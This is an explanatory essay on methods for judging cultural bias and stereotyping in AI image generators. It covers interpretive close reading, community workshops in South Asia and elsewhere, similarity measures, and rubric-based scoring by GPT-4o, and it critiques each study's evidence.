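Scholars of visual culture, who study how images get their meaning, use close reading. They examine a small number of pictures in detail and argue about what the details mean and where they come from. This can help researchers notice biases they would miss by counting, because a count covers only the categories chosen for it. Researchers have to notice a bias before they can retrain a model to find out what caused it.

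### What an image shows, suggests and draws on

The French critic Roland Barthes distinguished between what an image denotes, or literally shows, and what it connotes, or the ideas viewers associate with it. One of his examples was a pasta advertisement with tomatoes and a net bag. The advertisement's colours also connote "Italianicity", a general idea of Italy, to viewers with the right cultural knowledge, as Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models*. Connotations can differ sharply between places. A photograph of a thumb and forefinger joined in a circle means "OK" to Americans but is deeply offensive in Turkey or Brazil.

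In 1939 the art historian Erwin Panofsky divided interpretation into three levels. The viewer describes the visible forms, then identifies familiar symbols, and finally asks what the picture reveals about the period and outlook that produced it. Scholars of colonialism and gender add questions about power, such as who made pictures of whom and for what purpose. *The Use and Creation of Photographic Imagery in Global Health*, for example, describes how photography historically presented white people as civilised and reinforced the idea that they were saviours of others.

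### An elephant as a doctor

In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) interpret a picture they made with Midjourney 5.1, an image generator released in 2023 and since replaced. The prompt "doctors help children in Africa" produced an elephant in the role of a doctor, supervising children.

The prompt included doctors, children and Africa, but the generator added an animal and depicted it as the doctor.

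Alenichev and colleagues mention one connotation of the elephant, the stereotype of Africa as a vast savannah where people and animals live in harmony. Delta Air Lines relied on a similar association in 2014, when it tweeted a picture of a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. Other viewers might think of children's books, in which animals often have human jobs, and find the picture charming.

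The history behind the stereotype includes colonial writing, cartoons such as *The Lion King* and tourist advertising. Alenichev and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 films spanning 100 years, which found that one of the main portrayals of Africa was as a wilderness without cities. They also searched the web for such stereotypes and within a minute found a volunteering company offering elephant encounters as part of the "real Ghana experience". They conclude that the elephant was a predictable product of this history and not just a glitch.

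Africa's colonial history might explain why the generator associates Africa with elephants, but one picture can't show how often it does so. To test the explanation, researchers could request several hundred pictures of doctors helping children in Africa and the same number set in Australia. If kangaroos appeared in the Australian pictures as often as elephants appeared in the African ones, the generator would probably be adding famous local animals everywhere, and colonial history would explain less.

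### Black doctors and white patients

Alenichev and Kingori began this work in 2023 with the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens. They tried to get Midjourney to reverse a familiar scene in global health pictures, a white doctor rescuing a suffering Black child. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, the prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a white doctor helping Black children.

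Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) gives some of the numbers:

- In more than 350 pictures requested with Black doctors and white children, the children were almost always Black, and the doctors were white in about 22.
- In 152 pictures requested with traditional African healers and white children, 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints. One showed a Black healer with a white child, the only such pairing in the whole experiment.
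- In 150 pictures of HIV patients, 148 of the patients were Black.

The Ethox Centre says the team created "hundreds of visuals representing white saviour and Black suffering tropes", but only about 6% of the 350 pictures had white doctors. Most of the others presumably showed Black doctors with Black children, which may fit the stereotype of Black suffering but not that of the white saviour.

The generator did well when the team asked for Black African doctors alone or suffering white children alone, so it may have had trouble assigning different descriptions to two people in one picture. But if that were the only cause, it should have shown white doctors about as often as Black children. The word "African" may also have suggested a setting in Africa, where most children are Black. Asking for Black doctors and white children in a London hospital would help to separate these explanations.

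Interpreting the figure for HIV also requires a baseline. Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so proportionally representative images would also show a Black majority, though not one of 99%.

Alenichev told reporters that this was not a rigorous study. It still revealed a failure that counting doctors alone would have missed, because the generator could draw Black doctors when the prompt did not ask for white patients.

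The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua had a similar experience. When he asked Midjourney for elegant African men on a fashion runway, it returned images of people who looked poor and ragged. He then supplied about 40 photographs, including some pictures of his parents, and got the stylish older Africans he wanted. The generator could therefore produce such pictures, but did not do so by default.

The Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, where Grietens works, took the 2023 results as a sign that developers need more accurate datasets. In their later article, Alenichev and colleagues call such a remedy "comforting" and short-term because it doesn't change the real photographs or the history behind them. Better data might still change the image a charity gets when it asks for a picture of a doctor. The World Health Organization, Amnesty International and Plan International have all used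 generated images.

One reason for using generated images is to protect real people. Health Action International's *poverty porn and ai* argues that some organisations are looking for a loophole in the rule against exploitative pictures of the poor. A child in a generated image has no privacy to lose, but the image can still demean the people it seems to represent.

### 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion

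Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied close reading to a larger set of images in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*. They drew on feminist work in science and technology studies and took an intersectional approach, looking at how categories such as gender, race and class combine.

The researchers used 18 simple prompts to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, 20 for each prompt, and randomly chose ten of every 20. The prompts covered contrasts in status, political positions such as "feminist" and "conservative", and everyday activities such as eating. The researchers described the pictures in writing, discussed how they related to other images and organised their observations into themes. They report no fixed list of features to look for and no measure of agreement between readers.

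| Prompt, after "a color photograph of" | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|
| a person in poverty | Only darker-skinned people, in what looked like poorer countries |
| a rich person | Mostly white men, with dollar signs or European-style furniture |
| a criminal | Men of various ethnicities, in pictures resembling mugshots |
| a law enforcement official | Only white men, often with American flags |
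| an immigrant/refugee | Mostly men, all with darker skin |
| a citizen | Mostly men, with more varied skin tones |
| a worker | People in hard hats on building sites |
| an executive | People in suits and ties |

An ordinary audit of gender and skin tone would have found some of these patterns, but others depend on details that few auditors would think to count. In the images, immigrants and citizens wore clothes that looked a century old or more, and feminists seemed to belong to the 1960s to 1980s. When the researchers changed the prompt from "nurse" to "Indian nurse", the face changed but the hospital hardly did, so an audit that labelled only faces would have counted the result as a success.

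However, the nurse example came from earlier experimentation, not the random sample. So did an attempt to depict people eating fufu, a West African dish. The generator first showed East Asian people with what might have been rice or mashed potato. Adding "African Dish" to the prompt produced darker-skinned people, but the food still looked wrong to the researchers. They don't say how many such pictures they generated or how they chose the ones they show.

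Ten pictures per prompt are also too few to support words such as "exclusively". If a quarter of the generator's pictures of poor people showed light-skinned people, about 6% of random samples of ten pictures would still show none (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

The sample is even less informative about combinations of categories. Jääskeläinen and colleagues observe that the generator tended to vary one characteristic at a time, for example by including one man of colour among the rich and one white woman among the conservatives. This is an interesting hypothesis, but if a tenth of the people were women and a tenth were people of colour, and the two were unrelated, only one picture in 100 would show a woman of colour. Finding none in ten pictures is therefore no evidence of a pattern.

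An uncertain description can also weaken the interpretation built on it. The researchers say in their results that the pictures of nationalists contained ambiguous hints of a Confederate flag and were too unclear for definite conclusions. In their discussion, however, they treat the flag as one of the most explicit violent symbols they found and connect it with slavery and racism. Researchers should settle whether the pictures show a Confederate flag before discussing what it means.

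To analyze institutions, they rely on press reports and other research. They describe the $101 million that Stability AI raised in 2022, accusations that its founder exaggerated his achievements, and a lawsuit by Getty Images over the use of its photographs. They conclude that the problematic pictures reflect an industry that puts profit before social justice. This evidence is relevant to whether the company acted responsibly, but it doesn't explain any particular picture. For example, American police uniforms might be common in the output because many English captions come from the United States, regardless of who invested in the company.

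### Five frameworks for cultural evaluation

Yadav and colleagues want to bring this kind of interpretation into the tests that developers use. They examined 35 papers on culture and image-text models and found that many gave little theoretical basis for their categories or methods. One widely used test, CVQA, includes a photograph of a Philippine rice cake with questions about what it is called and when people sell it, but none about who usually makes or eats it or whether it has religious significance. Yadav and colleagues propose five frameworks to fill such gaps.

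| Framework | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processual grounding | Who defines the culture? | Members of a community take photographs of their own lives and explain what they mean |
| Material culture | How do people make and use the things shown? | A model has to say whether people make the rice cake at home or buy it from a stall |
| Symbolic encoding | What does the image stand for? | A model chooses between a caption about a white bird in flight and one about a dove symbolising peace |
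| Contextual interpretation | Who is looking, and what do they bring to the image? | People write prompts about their own culture and judge the pictures that result |
| Temporality | How has the meaning changed? | A model compares how newspaper advertisements portrayed women in the 1950s and how they do so today |

The frameworks are useful as a list of neglected questions, but Yadav and colleagues leave testing them to others. The first and fourth also overlap, since both give authority to members of the culture shown.

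The dove example shows how hard it is to turn connotation into a test. A model could pick the caption about peace only because it mentions a peace rally and the picture contains a crowd. A better test would offer two symbolic captions, one about peace and one about the Holy Spirit, and show doves both at a rally and in a church window. The model would then have to use the setting to choose between meanings.

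### Foka's paired prompts

*Playing Bias* (Foka, 2026) turns close reading into a classroom game with some of the controls of an experiment. Students write pairs of prompts that differ in a single cue, such as gender. Both prompts also contain the same unexpected symbol, or constant motif, meant to disrupt the generator's usual associations. Before generating the images, students choose at least three contrasts to look for, such as authority versus passivity.

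One exercise compared generated images of male and female carpenters, with ballet as the motif. The men looked competent and well equipped, while the women posed decoratively, with flowing hair or dramatic lighting. Only the gender in the prompt changed, so this comparison is fairer than one between a rich person and a poor person, whose surroundings would differ anyway.

A single pair of images can still mislead. Suppose a generator gives tools to 60% of carpenters of either sex. In 24% of pairs, the man will have tools and the woman won't (0.6 × 0.4). Foka's students fixed the random starting noise where the software allowed it, which makes pairs easier to compare. But a pattern found with one starting noise may not hold with another.

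The motif could also cause some of the difference. If most pictures of ballet in the training data show women in graceful poses, the word "ballet" may change the image of a female carpenter more than that of a male one. The comparison then shows how the generator combines women, carpentry and ballet, which may differ from how it usually depicts female carpenters. Foka plans to test other motifs. Running the same pairs without a motif would be the simplest check.

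In the pilot, 15 fine-arts students at the University of Ioannina in Greece played three games over six three-hour classes. In the first, they compared generated pictures with famous artworks, earning one point for an observation and two for an interpretation or a testable hypothesis. In the second, they wrote prompts that challenged stereotypes of housekeepers. The third game used the paired prompts.

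The teams produced 22 short memos, averaging about 173 words, and each memo made at least two connections between a visible detail and an interpretation. Foka reports that the students moved from general impressions to testable claims. But the assignment required them to cite visual evidence and state a hypothesis, so the memos are mainly evidence that the students followed instructions. The study had no comparison class, and only one person coded the results. The students also worked from one of Foka's own examples, which already showed the expected contrast between male and female workers.

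Foka reasonably calls the findings illustrative. They show that students without coding experience can do the exercise, but they are weak evidence that it improves students' judgement and even weaker evidence about image generators in general. A larger study could have one class play the games and another hold an ordinary discussion, then have assessors who don't know which class each student was in judge the students' readings of new images.

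### Checking a reading

Even a careful reader can guess wrongly about the cause of a pattern. In *How to Read an AI Image*, Salvaggio (2023) starts with pictures that catch the eye, forms a hypothesis about the training data and then extends it to a more random sample. In one example, DALL-E 2's pictures of "humans kissing" showed stiffly posed couples, always a man and a woman. A reader might naturally guess that the training data contained few same-sex couples.

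The online version, Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, describes how Salvaggio searched LAION's collection for "kissing" because OpenAI's data was not public. He found almost only women kissing women, probably because so much of the web is pornography. He also found that OpenAI's system flagged a request for two women kissing as explicit, but not one for two men. He therefore suggests that OpenAI's filter against sexual images had removed kissing women from the training data. This is plausible, but LAION's collection may differ from OpenAI's, and the filter doesn't explain why male couples were missing too.

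Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*, also consider close reading only partly useful for studying image generators. They study a model's outputs together with its training data and the companies and communities around it.

Researchers can also make the readings themselves more reliable. They can state how many pictures they generated and how they chose the ones they discuss, as Jääskeläinen and colleagues did for their 180 pictures, though not for the fufu. Several people can write down their interpretations separately before discussing them, so that the most confident person doesn't decide for everyone.

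Researchers can also look for pictures that don't fit the pattern. The one white child in the global health experiment contradicts the claim that the generator could never produce a Black healer with a white patient. The child was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces, which Alenichev considers a caricature of African dress. Salvaggio recommends counting such exceptions but says they don't undermine a claim about what is weak in the training data. That is reasonable for a claim about tendencies, as long as the researcher says how many exceptions would be too many.

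A follow-up count can show how common the pattern is. Beldagli and colleagues found that light-skinned people predominated in nearly all the medical roles they tested, which supports the impression that generators depict professionals as white by default. Researchers could check the observation about Indian nurses by generating 500 pictures, covering the nurses and asking people who know Indian hospitals where each scene seems to be. Other researchers have counted smiles and head tilts to test Goffman's account of deference.

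Using software to count connotations is riskier. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026) instructs a model to divide each picture into three to five signs and explain what they mean. But models can differ greatly in such judgements. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026), three CLIP-type models placed 301 artworks on a scale from apolitical to politically engaged. One put 59.4% of them on the engaged side and another only 4%. One model gave African masks the highest scores, while OpenAI's CLIP classed them as apolitical. A count based on any one of these models would therefore depend more on the model than on the art.

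### Whether readers should agree

When several people classify pictures, researchers often report how far their agreement exceeds chance. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers each call 90 of 100 pictures "passive" and give the same answer for 84. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, so the readers agree only slightly more than chance would predict.

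Many interpretive scholars don't aim for such agreement. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) found agreement scores in only about one in nine qualitative papers on how people use computers. *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) describes a method in which the researcher's own perspective is central to the analysis. Someone who grew up seeing charity posters of children from her own country may notice what other readers miss, and a majority vote would discard her observation. Two readers with the same background may also agree because they share a blind spot.

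Crabtree objects that reviewers too often judge qualitative research by sample sizes and agreement scores instead of by the insight it offers. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined how 919 publications used the 2019 guidelines and found a recurring tension between interpretation and measurement. They want researchers to show how they reached their understanding, and don't think a statement of the researcher's identity or an imitation of quantitative coding can replace that.

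This is a good defence of interpretation, but it doesn't cover every claim in a close reading. Saying that a doctor in a picture looks white is description, and readers who disagree about it should say so. "Exclusively" and "predominantly" are claims about frequency, which need a count even in an interpretive study. A claim about what the public sees in a picture needs evidence from viewers. Agreement among readers matters less when a scholar argues that a picture continues a colonial tradition, because that argument depends on the quality of the historical comparison.

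Disagreement between readers can be useful evidence. In 2023 the World Health Organization published a Midjourney picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". One reader might see sympathy for families who grow tobacco, while another might see one more nameless, starving African child. An organisation deciding whether to print the picture would need to know about both reactions, and a single agreed label would hide one of them.

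## Studies with the people and cultures depicted

Whether a generated picture demeans the people it seems to show depends partly on what the picture means to them, which scholars can't establish from their own readings. Some researchers have therefore asked people to judge pictures of their own cultures. These studies produce detailed accounts from small groups, but developers want scores for thousands of pictures, so much of this research concerns how to derive such scores from these accounts.

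### Thin and thick description

In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared two ways of describing a wink. A thin description covers only the closing of one eye. A thick description also covers what the person was doing by closing it, such as letting a friend in on a secret. The same movement could be a flirtation, a parody of someone else's wink or a rehearsal for one, and an observer has to know the people and the situation to tell which. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made thick description a central aim of ethnography.

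A thin evaluation of an image judges what it visibly contains, such as a woman in a sari, while a thick evaluation judges what the image means to people who know the culture. They might ask whether the sari suits the occasion, or whether always dressing Indian women in saris makes India look old-fashioned. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers increasingly use thin measures to evaluate cultural representation, which depends on this kind of meaning. They would still keep thin description, citing the anthropologist John Jackson, who regards it as a necessary starting point.

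### Workshops in South Asia

Qadri and colleagues at Google Research held workshops with 15 people from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. Local partners helped them find participants who differed in ways that matter in each country. For example, Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India.

Each participant first wrote prompts about familiar people and places, such as Punjabi women outside a well-known mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated pictures from these prompts, and each participant commented alone on whether the pictures were good representations. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". The groups then met for about four hours, in person in Pakistan and Sri Lanka and online in India, to discuss their judgements and try more prompts.

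The researchers sorted the participants' comments into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does the thing shown look like the real one? | Sri Lankans could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure |
| Missingness | Is something absent that people would expect? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed beaches |
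| Specificity | Does the picture show this culture or a related one? | An Indian participant thought the saris in a picture looked northern, and said that Marathi ones are a little different |
| Coherence | Do the parts of the scene belong together? | Women wore jewellery at a press club in Pakistan, where a participant said women go to protest |
| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about the people shown? | All the Pakistani men had beards, which participants connected with Western stereotypes |

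Software could check the first dimension against photographs, because a landmark like the Lotus Tower is one specific building. The others depend more on knowing how people live. For example, one picture showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. The boat and the building could both be accurate, but a participant said that nobody ever does this.

The complaint about beards applies to the set of pictures as a whole. A single picture of a bearded Pakistani man isn't wrong, but many Pakistani men, including one who was present, have no beard. One could check this complaint with a thin measure, by counting the beards.

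A participant from Kashmir explained how outsiders can misjudge diversity: "diversity in the First World might actually be monotony in my area". In Western countries, a picture of a woman in a hijab can be a way of including Muslims. Most people in Kashmir are Muslim, and when she asked for a Kashmiri woman, she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim. If an auditor treated hijabs as a sign of diversity everywhere, the score for Kashmir would improve as the pictures became more alike. Once someone has pointed this out, an auditor can easily correct the measure by counting the women without hijabs.

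Participants also disagreed about how images should show their country. In the Pakistani workshop, one asked whether the group wanted "very clean" images without electricity poles, and decided that these would not be accurate. Another said that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, but the group wanted stray cats and poles. One person defended pictures of women in traditional dress, saying that few Pakistani women dress otherwise. Another replied that one picture in four could still show a woman from a more modern setting.

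Some of them also learned about their own country. One described how people in Skardu, in the north, celebrate the festival of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests, and another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. So being Pakistani didn't qualify every participant to judge a picture of Nauroz.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that thin evaluations alone can't measure cultural representation. They did not score the same pictures with existing measures, so the workshops support a narrower claim that people use criteria an accuracy check would leave out.

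### Scores and discussions in eight countries

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) began as a plan for a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing how image generators depict cultures. The researchers listed cultural elements, from food to religious rituals, and discussed the list in online workshops with 34 people, most of them self-described experts in a relevant subject. The participants added elements such as posture and tribal marks, but warned against a universal test. The researchers dropped the benchmark and used the list to choose prompts for a study in which people would judge pictures of their own countries. Altogether, 59 people from 19 countries took part in the project.

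The researchers gave Google's Gemini 13 prompts for each of eight countries, such as "a birthday party in Ireland", and generated three pictures per prompt, or 312 in all. For each country, a member of the research team from that country and, on average, two other people from there judged the pictures. They scored how realistic and coherent each picture was, said whether it was stereotyped or demeaning, rated how it made them feel, and then discussed the pictures together.

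The scores often matched the discussions. Irish evaluators gave the birthday pictures very low scores and explained in the discussion that leprechaun hats, flags and shamrocks made the scene look like an Irish-themed party. But they reported fairly positive feelings about the family pictures, many of which contained alcoholic drinks, even though one evaluator lamented that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". The group had laughed at these pictures, which may explain the scores. Evaluators who lived abroad objected more than those in Ireland, because the drinking reminded them of slights they had experienced.

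Comparing scores between countries is harder. Swiss evaluators called every picture of Switzerland stereotyped and none demeaning, while Ugandan evaluators found 60% of theirs demeaning. The Swiss recognised an idealised image that their country promotes, partly to attract visitors. The Ugandans saw only rural and poorer places, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and one feared that such pictures would deter tourists. Counting only stereotypes would make Gemini's treatment of Switzerland look at least as bad as its treatment of Uganda, but the evaluators' discussions suggest that a stereotype does less harm when the people it depicts promote it themselves and benefit from it.

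These percentages also depend on who the few evaluators were. The Nigerian group found only 3% of its pictures demeaning. Its only woman, also the only member still living in Nigeria, objected to a picture that both men liked. Another group of three Nigerians might have given a very different figure. The researchers also noticed that Gemini's pictures were suspiciously alike when they entered similar prompts within a short time, so the 312 pictures may be less varied than one would expect from so many.

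### When evaluators disagree

Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its average over seven questions ranged from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan. Switzerland's average was 0.29, but this includes two scores of 1.00, because all the Swiss evaluators called every picture stereotyped and none demeaning. Their average for the other five questions is 0.01, so they agreed on those about as often as chance would predict.

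The evaluators disagreed, for example, about a picture of "a person in Switzerland". Two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German speaker, the only one to recognise the clothes as Bavarian lederhosen, from southern Germany, gave it 1. The average of 3.3 makes the picture look merely mediocre, and a majority vote would have recorded the French speakers' mistake.

The South Korean evaluators could all see that the faces in several pictures had double eyelids, but they disagreed about what the eyelids meant. The youngest found these pictures demeaning because she connected double eyelids with a harmful preoccupation with looks in South Korea. The two older evaluators did not find them demeaning. Their disagreement differs from that of the French-speaking Swiss, whose scores would probably change if they were told where lederhosen come from.

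Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, but both consisted of women of similar ages, so they may have overlooked the same things.

In the South Asian workshops, several people could explain their reactions only by saying "there's a vibe". This may reflect real knowledge, just as native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule. It may also reflect a dislike of generated images. A Swiss participant in one of Kiden and colleagues' workshops found the pictures unsettling but wondered whether she was biased because she knew that AI had made them. Researchers could test for such a bias by mixing in unlabelled real photographs. If the photographs also felt wrong, the feeling would be poor evidence against the generator.

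### Similarity scores and interviews

Ghosh (2026) compares computation with people's accounts more directly in *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington. One chapter examines Stable Diffusion 2.1, which newer generators have since replaced. Ghosh generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person from Peru", and used CLIP embeddings to measure their similarity. Ghosh also conducted 14 interviews with Stable Diffusion users and gave a ranking task to 133 people recruited online.

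A nonbinary British participant said in an interview that the pictures of nonbinary people looked like "women-lite". This led Ghosh to compare those pictures with the ones for "woman" and "man". The similarity scores were between 0.64 and 0.78 for "woman" and between 0.38 and 0.46 for "man", which supports the remark.

Both methods also found that the generator sexualised Latin American women. Software that detects sexual images gave the pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77 for "sexy", compared with 0.16 for British women. Stable Diffusion had also replaced 8 of the 50 Venezuelan pictures with black squares because its filter had flagged them as unsuitable. A Venezuelan interviewee was at first "too mad to talk". The interviewer had told her what the squares meant and that few prompts produced them, which may have added to her anger. Each interviewee saw only two sets of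 pictures, so the comparison between countries had to come from the software, but the software could not show how the pictures affected the women they were meant to depict.

The agreement on a third point is weaker than Ghosh suggests. The Venezuelan interviewee said that the women in the pictures all had the same nose, and Ghosh treats similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 within that set as confirmation. But the scores for the plain prompt "person" were higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, so the Venezuelan scores don't show that those women looked more alike than people in general. Using another measure, Ghosh did find much less variation in pictures of people from Egypt and Bangladesh than in those of Americans and Britons.

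In the ranking task, the two methods gave opposite results. Each participant chose 20 of the 50 pictures for "person" and arranged them in a diamond, with the picture closest to what they expected at the top. Ghosh compared these positions with each picture's average similarity to the rest of the set. The picture that ranked third for similarity appeared in 74 diamonds, and in 55 of them it was in the seventh or eighth row, near the bottom. The picture that people most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th for similarity.

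The similarity score measures how typical a picture is of the generator's output, and the ranking measures how well it fits people's expectations, so both results are valid even though they differ. The gap between them is evidence of how far the generator departs from what users want. It also means researchers couldn't use the similarity score to predict which pictures people would accept.

### From workshops to rubrics

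Developers can't hold a workshop for every new version of a generator, so Johnson and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tried to preserve what workshop participants knew in a form that a program could apply. They first used what the participants said to define the concept they wanted to measure, then decided how to score it.

The 27 participants came from three communities, and the researchers chose two objects for each:

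- Ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain discussed the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
- Nine people from Tamil Nadu in India discussed the mridangam, a drum, and Pallanguzhi, a board game in which players collect shells or seeds from rows of pits.
- Eight people from Kerala, also in India, discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long snake boat used in festival races.

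Each blind participant brought a partner, usually sighted, and listened to descriptions of five or ten pictures per object. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and looked at 16. Everyone said whether each picture could be shown to the public and why, and described what a good picture of the object needs.

The researchers used these discussions to write 48 yes-or-no criteria, with one rubric per object. For instance, a guide cane must be a long stick with white sections, a tip at the bottom and no curved handle. It must not look like a wooden walking stick, which mainly sighted people use. A picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion in its rubric.

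Johnson and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write rubrics without any participants. Its rubric for the saree was similar to the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person, and its rubric for the mridangam, a drum, left out the black disc on each head that shapes the tone.

Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop pictures, from 13% for the snake boat to 63% for Pallanguzhi. These percentages depend on group size. If one person in ten would dissent from the usual view of a picture, a group of four has a 34% chance of disagreeing about it, and a group of 20 has an 88% chance.

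The researchers left highly disputed criteria out of the rubrics. For example, participants disagreed about whether a picture of a guide cane with red reflective tape was appropriate, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Yet the researchers had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the cane's user is deafblind. A picture of a cane with red tape would pass the rubric as an illustration for an article about blindness, although people who know the signal would think the cane's owner was also deaf. Each blind participant attended a separate workshop, so they couldn't discuss the disagreement with one another. Discussing it together might have produced a better criterion, such as accepting red tape only when the picture is meant to show a deafblind person's cane.

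### People and GPT-4o apply the rubrics

The researchers then used five generators to make 50 new pictures of each object. The team member who had run the relevant workshops applied each rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it five times per picture. The human results in the table therefore reflect one researcher's judgment under the rubric, not votes by participants. The last column shows how often GPT-4o would have agreed with the researcher if it had rejected every picture.

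| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 78% to 88% of the time, but the researchers had rejected most of the pictures. For every object except the guide cane, a program that rejected every picture would have agreed with them at least as often.

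For Pallanguzhi, the researcher accepted 9 of the 50 pictures and rejected 41. GPT-4o agreed with about 37 of the rejections (90%) but only about 2 of the acceptances (22%), so it matched the researcher on 39 of the 50 pictures (78%). It also accepted about 4 pictures that the researcher had rejected, so only about a third of the pictures it accepted met the researcher's standard.

Errors like these could mislead a developer. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five generators, made ten pictures of the game Pallanguzhi, and eight were good. The other four generators made only one good picture between them. GPT-4o accepted only about 6 of all 50 pictures, including about 2 of the 9 good ones, so it can have accepted at most about 4 of GPT Image-1's ten. GPT-4o's scores would therefore have hidden much of GPT Image-1's advantage.

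A picture must meet every criterion to be accepted, so small errors in judging each one add up. The Pallanguzhi rubric has eight criteria. If GPT-4o had an 80% chance of recognising that a good picture met each one, and its errors were independent, it would accept only 17% of good pictures (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Some criteria, such as whether the board is teak, are also hard for anyone to judge from a picture. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on that criterion 56% of the time, compared with 98% on whether a cane had white sections.

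GPT-4o did much better with the saree, recognising 87% of the good pictures and 88% of the bad ones. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may apply all the rubrics more accurately.

People from Kerala might still have accepted some of the 50 snake boat pictures, because the rubric was stricter than the workshop participants. Most participants accepted 4 of 16 earlier snake boat pictures, counting those they thought needed improvement, but only one of the 16 met the rubric. The rubric was also stricter than the participants for the other three Indian objects. People can overlook a small fault, whereas the rubric required a picture to meet every criterion. If the snake boat's ten criteria were independent, a picture with a 90% chance of meeting each one would have only a 35% chance of meeting them all.

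The prompts may also have caused some of the failures. Stable Diffusion 3 produced pictures of food and buildings when given only the name "Chundan Vallam", so the researchers used longer descriptions, written by DALL-E 3's software, for the Stable Diffusion and Flux models. Their example for the boat specifies "intricate carvings", although the rubric requires a plain bow, and their example for the saree specifies one "neatly folded", although the rubric requires the pleats and drape to show. These descriptions can't explain every failure, since GPT Image-1 was given only the boat's name and also failed every time.

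### What the rubrics keep and lose

The rubrics show developers what to fix. All the mridangams from DALL-E 3, Flux and the Stable Diffusion models lacked the black disc, whereas GPT Image-1 usually failed by adding decoration to the drum's body. Developers can use the same criteria to check whether later generators have improved. Anyone who thinks a criterion is wrong can remove it and recalculate the scores, which is harder to do with an overall impression from a workshop.

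Of the dimensions that Qadri and colleagues describe, the rubrics cover incorrectness, missingness and specificity fairly well. For example, they rule out snake boats that look like Thai or Chinese ones. They cover some aspects of coherence, such as what the oarsmen wear, but hardly any connotations. Such rubrics score one picture at a time, so they could not detect that every Pakistani man in a set had a beard.

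The written criteria also left out some of what the participants had said. Johnson and colleagues had a second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, apply each rubric. The two researchers agreed on all the snake boats but on only 64% of the guide canes. GPT-4o had agreed with the first researcher on 84% of the guide canes. One criterion says that a saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The researcher who had run the workshop remembered that participants accepted a decorated border, but the second researcher rejected any decoration. Clearer wording or example pictures would help in such cases.

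Researchers could also preserve disagreement in the scores. If three of five participants would show a picture and two would not, the researchers could report 60% together with the reasons on each side. The developer would still have to decide whether a picture that 40% of participants reject is good enough.

### Who speaks for a community

Ghosh interviewed one or two people per country and refuses to treat them as representatives of their cultures. Doing so would make a country look uniform, as the generator does, and would burden the interviewees with speaking for everyone. One Bangladeshi interviewee belongs to a small Indigenous community and saw nobody who looked like her in 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women. "We're small but we're there," she said. If her community were 1% of the population, a generator that matched the population exactly would still leave it out of about 60% of sets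 of 50 pictures (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Her account is therefore weak evidence that the generator showed her community less often than its share of the population, but it is a good reason to doubt that proportional representation is enough for very small groups.

How researchers recruit participants also limits whose views they hear. Johnson and colleagues recruited their Indian participants through their own social networks and held the workshops in English. An oarsman who speaks only Malayalam, the language of Kerala, could not have taken part. Only four people discussed the snake boat. If 30% of people in Kerala objected to some feature of a picture, a random group of four would include no objectors 24% of the time, and the feature would seem undisputed. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out disputed criteria may also reproduce the views of a dominant group.

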